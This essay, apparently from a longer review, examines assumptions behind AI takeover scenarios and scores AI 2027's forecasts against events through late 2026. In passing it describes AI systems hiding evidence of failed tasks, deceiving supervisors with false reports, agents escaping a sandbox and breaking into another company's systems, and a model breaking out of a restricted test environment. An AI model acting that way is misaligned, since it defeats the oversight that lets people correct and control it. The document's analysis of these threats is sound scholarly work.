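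Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known sceptic of AI hype, once made the distraction argument himself. When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out in 2025, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distracting the public and distracting the groups that lobby governments, and thought neither had happened. He believed the campaigners for safety and for ethics had benefited from each other, although they were generally reluctant to work together.

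### What the critics gain

Bloor's rule that the same kinds of cause should explain true and false beliefs applies here too. AlgorithmWatch exists to campaign about automated systems already in use, so it loses influence if politicians worry about superintelligence instead. The Algorithmic Justice League depends on foundations that care about present harms. Belsunces Gonçalves presents his theory as a contribution to the new field of hype studies, which held its first conference at his own university in September 2025. Scholars in that field depend on there being hype to study. O'Sullivan complains that young researchers follow money and prestige towards superintelligence. A young researcher who moved into algorithmic bias because of a Ford Foundation grant would be responding to the same kind of incentive, although much less money is available for that work.

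Other critics, including Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue in which Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared, say that the power and ideology of a few industrialists already constrain what mainstream computer science publications can contain (quoted in Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024). If they are right, the pressure could silence warnings about extinction as easily as warnings about bias, depending on which the industrialists dislike.

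The largest financial interest in the debate may lie with those who play down the risks. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in technology companies, opposed SB 53. The Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047 premature, an argument much closer to the tobacco executives' request for more research than anything in the extinction statement. Kayser-Bril himself mentions that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in 2026 that the evidence of addictive design was too weak. A company that expects regulation can profit from doubt about both present and future harms.

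## Religious, cultural and philosophical assumptions in the scenarios

People with nothing to gain from a scenario can still build it on beliefs they have never defended. Critics have found several such beliefs in stories of AI disaster, from a religious pattern of doom and salvation to the idea that AI develops on its own, without factories, power stations or governments.

An undefended belief does not refute a scenario if the argument works without it. For example, a surveyor who thinks a house is cursed may also be right that its beams are rotten. Her warning that the roof will fall does not depend on the curse if she can point to the rot, but it is unsupported if the curse is her only reason.

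### A religious pattern

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2008) compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. He found three shared elements: alienation in the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. His main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019), the two men expected computers to overtake the human mind and people to keep up by moving their minds into machines. These new beings would then spread across the universe in what Moravec called a "Mind Fire".

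Moravec and Kurzweil described a future they hoped for. In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) note that Geraci's account centres on rebirth, while recent talk of AI centres on disaster and extinction. Hopeful books and takeover scenarios therefore resemble the religious texts in different ways.

| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Takeover scenarios |
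|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the present | Suffering and oppression | Bodies learn slowly and die | Nothing in particular, since the present is what people stand to lose |
| Opposed forces | Good and evil | Mind and body, machine and biology | People and an AI that is usually indifferent to them |
| Source of the knowledge | Revelation from God | Trends in computing | Arguments about goals and abilities |
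| The new world | God's kingdom | Machine minds that fill the universe | A world without people |
| New bodies | Purified bodies | Minds copied into machines | None |
| Who is saved | The righteous | People who merge with machines | Nobody, including those who gave the warning |

Takeover scenarios do not promise salvation to those who believe in them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a bioweapon kills the people who predicted it along with everyone else. Wishful thinking is therefore a poor explanation of the story, although many people who fear AI also hope for a great deal from it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, quoted by Religion News Service, write that "nearly all AI Doomers think that AI development is a net good". In an essay introduced by Geraci and Robinson, the anthropologist Beth Singler argues that both the hope and the fear grow out of anxiety.

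The AI scenario that most resembles damnation appeared in 2010 on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. A member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea because it had distressed some readers, and others said it reminded them of Sunday school. People who reject religion can evidently reinvent parts of it, but neither Bostrom's scenario nor *AI 2027* relies on such a punishment.

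*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) claims that AI warnings follow the six stages of a typical end-times story: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a period of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a divine rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the trials, and the rescuer is the engineer who makes superintelligence safe. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

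The six stages fit only because Thelot combines the beliefs of different people. Optimists supply the prophecy that AI will free people from their bodies, and pessimists supply the threat to survival. The two groups also disagree about how the stages connect. In Thelot's religious pattern, paradise can't arrive without the cataclysm, whereas in a takeover scenario a good future depends on avoiding extinction.

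Even if warnings about AI perfectly matched religious prophecies of the end of the world, that would not justify ignoring them. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. A warning about a real asteroid would include a prophecy, a threat to survival and a rescue by experts. Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. The list is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it could never include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

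Lagerkvist and colleagues compare public figures in AI with the prophets of the Hebrew Bible, and think that figures such as Altman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari unintentionally draw on a shared memory of prophecy. The comparison fits these figures' warnings better than their other statements, because biblical prophets warned of disasters that people might still avert.

Their evidence for this hidden memory is thin. They gathered material partly by searching for articles that combined AI with the apocalypse or doomsday, so they were likely to find religious-sounding language. They count Altman's habit of saying what "we'll see in the coming years" as a sign of prophecy, though they admit that it may sound commonplace. Harari denies being a prophet, and they reply that the prophet Amos denied it too. If both claiming and denying that one is a prophet count as signs of prophecy, it is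 hard to imagine what would count against the theory.

Geraci makes a stronger causal claim in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), attributing the belief in transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds to the Judaeo-Christian ideas that pervade Western cultures. He may be right about why the belief spread so easily, but the argument that AI could take over contains no religious premise. Bostrom's treacherous turn requires an AI with harmful goals and a reason to hide them, and an atheist from any culture could assess whether either is likely.

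The religious pattern may have more influence on the range of endings that authors consider. *AI 2027* has two, extinction and largely benign rule by a committee. Many ordinary futures would fall between them, such as one in which AI causes repeated accidents and makes some countries much richer but neither destroys nor transforms humanity. Such futures make dull stories, but an author still needs a reason to leave them out, and the usual one is that an intelligence explosion would leave little time for intermediate outcomes. If that premise is wrong, the case for expecting only extremes fails too. Geraci raises a similar doubt in *Engineering Prophecies*, without mentioning religion, when he writes that champions of godlike machines rarely address how large a leap they are assuming.

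### Intelligence as a claim to power

Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, finds in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that people have often used the concept of intelligence to justify ruling over others. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature because they lack reason, and that men have more reason than women. For most of the next two thousand years, European rulers relied more on divine or inherited right. The argument from intelligence returned in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with talented ones and colonial powers needed to justify conquest.

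Scientists then tried to measure the supposed hierarchy. In the nineteenth century they measured skulls, but this failed because the facts did not fit the hierarchy. The English scientist Francis Galton tried to measure mental ability itself and coined the word "eugenics" for breeding better human stock. During the First World War, American psychologists gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits. In 1923 Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank what he regarded as races, with "Nordic" people at the top. He later admitted that the analysis was baseless, but by then it had helped bring about much stricter immigration laws.

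Cave suggests that this habit of equating intelligence with dominance also encourages the fear of superintelligence, because people who think intelligence entitles them to rule will expect a more intelligent machine to rule them. In a talk reported by CSaP, a science policy centre in Cambridge, he also traced doomsday views of AI partly to the way people have understood intelligence.

Cave says that misuse of the concept of intelligence does not discredit all research on measuring it, and he takes no side on whether general intelligence is real. The same caution applies to AI, because writers on takeover say only that a superintelligent machine could rule, not that it would deserve to. Showing that intelligence gives no one a right to power would not settle whether such a machine could win a conflict.

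Colonial history is also relevant to that second question. European powers conquered with superior technology, then treated the technology as proof of superior minds. If they won through weapons and organisation, their victories are not evidence that greater intelligence brings power, which supports Ernest Davis's objection to Bostrom. The victories are still evidence that a group with much better technology can destroy societies that lack it, so an AI that could design and build better weapons would be dangerous whether or not anyone called it more intelligent.

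Takeover scenarios also tend to treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. Cave quotes a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". He replies that for most of the last two thousand years people would probably have thought this obviously false. In the eighteenth century people valued hard work and thrift most, and even Galton thought that achievement required zeal and hard work as well as ability.

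The assumption that intelligence is a single scale matters most to the intelligence explosion. If it is true, an AI that makes itself a better programmer also becomes a better negotiator and biologist. If intelligence is instead a collection of separate skills, an AI could become a superb programmer and remain a clumsy negotiator, and seizing control would probably take several skills. Such an AI might build other systems to supply the missing skills, but that would depend on whether the data and experience needed to learn each one were available, rather than on there being a single scale.

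Some arguments don't rely on a single scale of ability. Bareis and colleagues quote the philosopher Leonard Dung, who says only that a dangerous AI would presumably need to surpass people in some strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and science, and be fairly competent in many others. Gradual disempowerment requires even less, because an AI can take over a person's job just by doing that one job more cheaply.

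In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba objects that some scenarios assume any intelligent actor will try to dominate because natural selection made animals that way. He sees no reason why a program that pursues a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. The objection works against stories that rely on animal instinct, but Bostrom's AI seeks control only as a means of making paperclips. To answer Bostrom, a critic has to show that an AI with such a goal would be unlikely to pursue it so thoroughly, or that its makers could stop it.

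### Does a dangerous machine need a mind?

Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of the 81 papers in their review describe out-of-control AI in terms of consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. One author expected AI to develop motives when it became aware of its "own mortality". The reviewers object that such papers take for granted a functionalist theory of mind, which holds that a mental state depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, so a computer with the right organisation could have one. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists have disputed this theory for decades.

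The argument that AI is dangerous does not depend on whether machines can be conscious, though that question is disputed. Wiener's bottle factory would ruin its owner without feeling anything, and so would an AI that makes paperclips. If no machine could ever be conscious, only scenarios that require feelings, such as Čapek's resentful robots, would be ruled out. Papers that rest the argument on consciousness therefore defend a weaker version of it than they could.

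Whether the machines are conscious affects how bad a takeover would be. Harari, whom Lagerkvist and colleagues quote, fears that AI could extinguish "the light of consciousness itself". That would not happen if the machines replacing people were conscious. Two authors in the review suggest that humanity might prepare for its extinction by creating humanoid robots as its "heirs". Whether such robots would be any consolation depends partly on whether anything could matter to them.

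### Evidence from other countries

If Christian stories or colonial ideas about intelligence produced the fear of AI, that fear should be weaker in places where those stories or ideas had less influence. A 2022 study by Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, summarised by Oldenburg and Papyshev, examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive and treated the uncertainty about its future as a reason for political leadership, but they differed in the cultural, political and economic details.

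Three of these countries have a long Christian history and China does not, so a Christian past does not seem necessary for believing that AI will transform society. The study is weaker evidence about fear of AI, because governments publish AI strategies largely to attract investment and talent and so have little reason to discuss extinction. Chinese officials may also have taken some of their language from American documents.

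Lagerkvist and colleagues cite work by Cave and Kanta Dihal as evidence that culture shapes what people expect of AI and how they respond to it. Researchers could use public opinion surveys to test whether fear of an AI takeover also varies by culture, but only if the surveys include specific questions about it. People who say that AI makes them nervous may be thinking of their jobs, fraud or government surveillance. Researchers would also have to allow for differences in trust in government and for the influence of Hollywood films such as *The Terminator*, which has reached audiences far outside the West.

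Researchers could also test Cave's idea within one country. If the fear comes from ranking people by intelligence, those who believe most firmly in such rankings should be the most afraid of superintelligence, even after controlling for education and knowledge of AI. If they were no more afraid than others, the history of intelligence testing would explain much less about the fear.

### Longtermism and the TESCREAL label

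Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is among the most important moral tasks. Bareis and colleagues say that it ranks all possible future people above those alive today. Longtermists usually say instead that a future life counts as much as a present one, and that future lives could be far more numerous. One author in the review, Hyde, calls it "utter folly" to think that people could have obligations to anyone a million years away.

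Whether this doctrine makes a difference depends on the size of the risk. One estimate in the review puts the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, given advances in AI agents based on language models, at about 0.05%. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 0.05% chance of extinction amounts to 4 million expected deaths among them. That is ample reason to worry, even for someone who cares only about the living.

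If the chance of extinction were instead one in ten billion, the expected number of deaths among people alive today would be less than one. If extinction would also prevent the lives of ten thousand trillion future people (an invented figure), the expected loss would be a million lives. Longtermism therefore matters most to people who think the danger is very unlikely but want to give it priority anyway. It doesn't change the probability, and people who put the risk at 0.05% or higher don't need it to justify that priority.

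Bareis and colleagues also argue that precise probabilities make speculation look objective and turn authors into "experts", which makes longtermist reasoning easier to promote. That is a fair warning about the example of one in ten billion. Nobody can estimate a probability that small for an unprecedented event, so any conclusion that depends on the figure depends on a guess.

Critics often treat longtermism as part of a larger package. In 2024 the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven movements under the name TESCREAL:

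- **Transhumanism** aims to improve the human body and mind through technology.
- **Extropianism** is an early, especially optimistic form of transhumanism.
- **Singularitarianism** expects a technological singularity and wants to bring it about safely.
- **Cosmism** looks forward to intelligent life spreading through space.
- **Rationalism** is the movement around LessWrong, whose members try to reason better.
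- **Effective altruism** tries to work out how to do the most good.
- **Longtermism** gives great weight to the distant future.

The title of their article links the bundle to eugenics. Grouping the movements together is partly justified, because they share members, forums and the expectation that AI will change everything. Kurzweil's hopes and Bostrom's fears both start from the prospect of machines that surpass people. Someone who grew up in one of these movements may not notice that other people find this starting point strange.

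But the members of the bundle disagree about what to do. Grba, who describes a smaller complex of transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being), concedes that existential risk studies and effective altruism are "not monolithic". Lagerkvist and colleagues describe an open dispute between accelerationists, who want to speed AI up, and "doomers", who want to slow it down, but add that individuals such as Altman often belong to both camps.

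Lumping these groups together can also lead to mistakes. Bareis and colleagues describe the investor Marc Andreessen as a figure from the longtermist movement, and say his political connections helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. Yet Oldenburg and Papyshev chose Andreessen's manifesto to represent the accelerationists, the camp most hostile to that agenda, and his firm opposed the Californian safety bill SB 53. Putting Andreessen in the same group as people who want to regulate him does not help predict what he or they will do.

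The argument that AI is dangerous does not depend on the bundle either. Wiener warned about learning machines long before anyone spoke of effective altruism or longtermism, and a reader can reject all seven movements and still think he was right.

### AI without chips, power stations or politics

The review by Bareis and colleagues is the most systematic evidence for the claim that scenarios treat AI as a lone agent. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for English-language papers on AI and existential risk. They found 188 papers after removing duplicates, kept 110 after reading the abstracts, and then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

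A review of 81 papers found that almost none discussed the conditions on which AI depends, such as chips, training data, server farms, investment and politics. None started from conditions such as financial bubbles or rivalry over chips. Most presented AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply increase. The reviewers call this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts.

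There were a few exceptions. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that research productivity was falling and that chipmakers would run into physical limits. Leggett wrote that the corporate market is already a machine that controls people better than any human could, with a return on capital as its only goal. This resembles Chiang's comparison between companies and AI, but Leggett used it to warn about the power of whoever owns the technology.

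The review is less informative about the most influential scenarios. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, but they left these out because they expected peer-reviewed papers to have better arguments. This excluded Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the search came too early for *AI 2027* and "Gradual Disempowerment", where politics and economics are central. The reviewers also report that "almost no" paper discussed background conditions. They don't give a number, but they published the full list of papers so that others can check.

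The omission is serious for the papers they did read. The intelligence explosion depends on how much AI can speed up research, and part of research is waiting for experiments to run on chips. Suppose a hypothetical project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 80 thinking and writing code and 20 waiting for results. If AI does the thinking and coding a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 20 days, which is only about five times as fast. To reach the 2,000-fold increase that *AI 2027* describes for superintelligence, the whole project would have to take 72 minutes. AI could reduce the waiting by designing smaller or better experiments, but a scenario has to explain how far that can go.

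An AI that escaped control would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips, so it would have to persuade people to keep working for it or replace them with robots first. In *AI 2027*, the AI therefore waits until it has enough robots. A takeover that depended on building a robot workforce would take longer and be easier to notice, and people might resist, as Jedlička expects. Dependence on supply chains is thus a stronger reason to doubt that a takeover would be sudden than to doubt that it could happen.

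The race and gradual disempowerment scenarios do not need a lone agent, because competition drives both. Adding politics and economics makes them more detailed and sometimes more alarming.

### Assumptions in the rival camps

Oldenburg and Papyshev also looked for assumptions among the critics of AI scenarios. They compared one text from each of three camps. A 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, represented the existential-risk camp. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto represented the accelerationists. The 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, represented critical scholars, who concentrate on the harm AI does now. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined the future each text advocated, who would win and lose, what role science played and how much people could still change.

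| Camp | The future it wants | What stands in the way | Premise on which its case depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (MIRI) | Human survival, through an international halt or strict limits | Laboratories that do not take the danger seriously | A superintelligent AI would probably have goals that conflict with human well-being |
| Accelerationist (Andreessen) | Abundance through constant growth | Regulation and pessimism | Growth in free markets eventually benefits everyone |
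| Critical (DAIR) | Technology that marginalised communities help to shape and can refuse | Unequal power and the pursuit of profit | Giving those communities more power would lead to better technology |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat AI's path as fixed, which narrows the choices that governments consider. The evidence is strongest for Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve every material problem and dismisses critics as Luddites or communists. MIRI fits the conclusion less well. It predicts disaster if anybody builds a superintelligence under present conditions, but it also asks governments to prevent this, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed.

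The claim fits DAIR least well. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves report that DAIR sees AI as something people can reshape or reject. They base the charge of fatalism against critical scholars on other writers, who they say suggest that the harm is too deeply embedded for regulation to help. They also credit the critical camp with influencing the EU's AI Act, which would be surprising if its members thought regulation futile. They acknowledge that one text per camp is a small sample, and such a sample also cannot show how much members of a camp disagree.

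Critics also rely on philosophical premises. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025), Rainer Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, argues that AI systems have no agency because people give them their goals. He also says that AI cannot lie, since lying requires knowing the truth and intending to depart from it. He wants to keep responsibility with the companies that build and use AI, which is a good reason to be careful with words.

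When used to answer the danger argument, the premise is no stronger than the functionalism that Bareis and colleagues criticise. A system's false reports can lead its supervisors to keep it running, whether or not philosophers would call the reports lies. Rehak also wrote that language models can only recombine their training texts, and that no existing system was general-purpose. That description does not fit the OpenAI agents that escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Classifying those agents as tools would not have prevented the escape, though OpenAI is still responsible for what they did, as Rehak would insist.

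## Which parts of a scenario can be tested

*AI 2027* contains hundreds of statements, from a test score on a given date to the end of humanity, and they differ in when and how people can check them. Critics who dismiss all of it because nobody can check the ending make much the same mistake as defenders who accept the ending because the revenue figures came true.

### Four kinds of statement

| Kind of statement | Example from *AI 2027* | How people can check it |
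|---|---|---|
| Dated and measurable | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | Look up the best score on that date |
| About how a model behaves | In rigged demonstrations, the AI hides evidence that it failed a task | Set up similar demonstrations with real models |
| Conditional | If the AI escaped and wanted to copy itself, it might manage to | Ask a model to try inside a sealed test environment |
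| Final catastrophe | The AI kills everyone with a bioweapon | Nobody would be left to check |

Some predictions are harder to score than they look because their wording is vague. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", and its authors counted this as accurate because releases had sped up. One reader had expected something closer to daily or weekly retraining, and graded the prediction between B- and B. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is also vague. Redwood Research had to define the phrase in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* before anyone could test the prediction.

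Researchers can test a scenario's claims about AI behaviour before its predicted dates arrive. They can put today's models in situations like those in the story and count how often the models do what it describes. The results depend on how realistic the situations are, since a model may behave differently in real use.

Researchers can test the "then" part of a conditional claim without testing the "if". In *AI 2027* a safety team finds that an AI called Agent-2 might be able to survive and spread if it escaped and wanted to. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had instructed its model Claude Mythos Preview to break out of a restricted environment, and that the model had combined four security flaws, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. This is evidence about what a model can do when told to, but not about whether it would try to escape without being told to. Policymakers also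 use conditional claims when they test a proposed rule by writing a story in which a government adopts it.

A prediction of extinction is hard to bet on because nobody could see it come true. On a forum page about the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against advanced AI arriving soon. The reader conceded that the offer would not suit people certain that doom or utopia will follow, presumably because money would be useless to them either way.

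Human survival is still evidence about forecasts of extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of extinction by 2035 and another gives 5%. If people are alive in 2036, the evidence favours the second forecaster by almost two to one, because the second gave survival a 95% chance and the first gave it 50%. This doesn't show that the first forecaster was wrong, since that forecast made survival as likely as extinction.

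### Why the whole story is less likely than its parts

A scenario can be very unlikely to come true in full and still be right about most of its steps. Suppose it has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%, but on average eight of them would happen.

The steps in *AI 2027* are not independent. If AI speeds up AI research, most of the later steps become more likely too. For example, a scenario might have ten steps, with a 75% chance that conditions make each step 95% likely and a 25% chance that they make each step only 35% likely. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all ten happen is about 45%, compared with 11% if the steps were independent. Critics who multiply the overall probabilities of the steps therefore tend to underestimate how likely a connected scenario is.

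Even so, a detailed story stays improbable when some of its details are guesses. In the scenario, the AI comes to value things such as power and survival for their own sake. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, recalled that the group had given this particular outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, because an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict.

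A disaster can be much more likely than any one scenario that leads to it. If a hundred mutually exclusive scenarios ended in disaster and each had a 0.2% chance, the chance of disaster would be 20%. The same is true of scenarios that end well, so a low probability for *AI 2027* as written is not evidence for or against disaster.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, which can also make it too fast. Suppose each of ten steps has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking six. One month is the most likely length for every step, so the story takes ten months. But the average step takes three months, so the average total is 30 months. Averages tend to be longer in this way because a step can be delayed for a very long time but can't take less than zero time.

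### How *AI 2027* has scored

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each quantity moved with how fast it moved in the scenario, so a pace of 50% means that it moved half as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario had the leading company reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, after six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

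| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The AI Futures Project concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on track. The 65% depends heavily on the method. The group averaged its results within categories such as computing power and revenue, then across the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Without this grouping, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The group reasonably rejected those figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it thought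 less important.

The average also hid a large shortfall in uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of the prediction, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, which was at 80% when the group graded its predictions, had since risen past the prediction.

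Part of the shortfall arose because the authors had lowered their starting estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The gain from AI is also hard to measure. In an early 2025 trial, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, developers who had also taken part in the first were about 18% faster with AI, though the uncertainty range was 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thought the true gain could be larger, because the trial was missing developers and tasks for which AI helped most.

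If progress runs at a fraction of the story's pace, dividing the time a milestone takes in the story by that fraction gives the time it would take. In the story, AI takes over coding at the leading company around January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the story's pace, this would take 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, which moves it to around December 2027.

| Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
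|---|---|---|
| As in the story | 21 months, January 2027 | 33 months, end of 2027 |
| 75% | 28 months, August 2027 | 44 months, December 2028 |
| 65% | 32 months, December 2027 | 51 months, July 2029 |

A slowdown of about a third therefore delays the scenario by only a year or two. But the method assumes that everything slows by the same factor and that this factor stays constant. When the AI Futures Project allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, it estimated that the period between these two milestones would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

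In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again and found that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of its pace, which Kokotajlo summed up as about 75%. Some of the improvement on the earlier 65% may come from changes to the list of predictions. The group had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the one with the poor SWE-bench result, and the predictions for computing power in late 2025, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

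The worst misses were about politics and society. In the story, China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026, but as far as the group could tell, this had not happened. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the group had chosen. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but if forecasters can replace a measure after a prediction fails, no forecast can be shown to be wrong. Their prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was close, and the gap they found was about seven months.

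An independent tracker of 53 predictions from the story offers another view. The person who runs it works on AI projects for companies in Hamburg and has no connection with the authors. These were the counts in April 2026:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The compiler noted that 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) were confirmed, ahead or on track. Without the 22 that were emerging or not yet testable, the figure is 27 of 31 (87%). It is hard to tell from either figure how difficult the predictions were. The AI Futures Project admitted that one passage, on how companies train their models to follow a written list of principles, was already true when it was published.

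The tracker's compiler also found that risks were arriving before the abilities that should have produced them. In the story, the leading company's AI becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027, but Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws about a year earlier. Anthropic's testers attributed this ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which is also how the story explains its AI's hacking.

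Some other matches are looser. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a forecaster who had helped with the original timeline listed parallels between the story and real events. One pairs the story's officials, who sideline "AI safety sympathizers" working on AI, with the US defence secretary, who designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 after a dispute over safeguards. A federal judge later blocked the designation. The story describes suspect individuals, though, while the real target was a whole company. Without a resolution criterion, a reader who wants a match can often find one. The forecaster admitted that a story's accuracy is hard to evaluate, and moved FutureSearch's own date for AI that outperforms the best human coders only from 2032 to 2031.

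### The mathematics behind the dates

The dates in *AI 2027* drew on a numerical model as well as on imagination. The model's main input was the time horizon, measured by METR, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time it would take a person.

The result depends strongly on whether the doublings of the time horizon take the same time or get shorter. Suppose each doubling takes 5.5 months. Ten doublings, which make the horizon about a thousand times longer, then take 55 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before (an illustrative figure), ten doublings take only 36 months, and infinitely many would take 5.5 ÷ 0.1, or 55 months, the same time that steady growth needs for ten. Anyone who assumes accelerating growth has therefore assumed much of the conclusion, and the two kinds of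 growth are hard to tell apart from early data.

The AI Futures Project accepted much of this. It called the weaknesses of the method "huge", because people disagree strongly about how the curve bends and nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automating a programmer's whole job. A graph the group had shared alongside the story also contained an error. By February 2026 the measured time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the group had meant to show, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one it had published.

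In August the group added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift. The uplift method takes the speed-up from AI, subtracts one to get the gain, and assumes that the gain keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that AI would replace human programmers at a speed-up of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

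But the inputs are uncertain. If AI was making programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, near the top of the range from METR's trial, the same calculation gives May 2029. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months, as staff surveys at Anthropic suggested, it gives November 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates, and he became somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. The group acknowledged that its existing views might have unconsciously biased its choices, though it had tried not to look at the results while making them.

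### A forecast that missed in the other direction

Three months later, the group's forecasts of how much AI research would accelerate turned out to have been too cautious. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published their findings on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They would not have been surprised if the true overall speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

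METR based its public estimate mainly on one index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

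*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, something other than human labour, such as waiting for experiments to run, must have limited the company's overall progress to about double. They may also have overestimated their productivity, as people in such surveys often do.

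Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. METR took no payment for the work, but its independence is limited because it depends on Anthropic for access.

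On 10 November the AI Futures Project responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. One way to get about 1.7 is to take 80% of a doubling in multiplicative terms, or 2 to the power of 0.8. This acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November.

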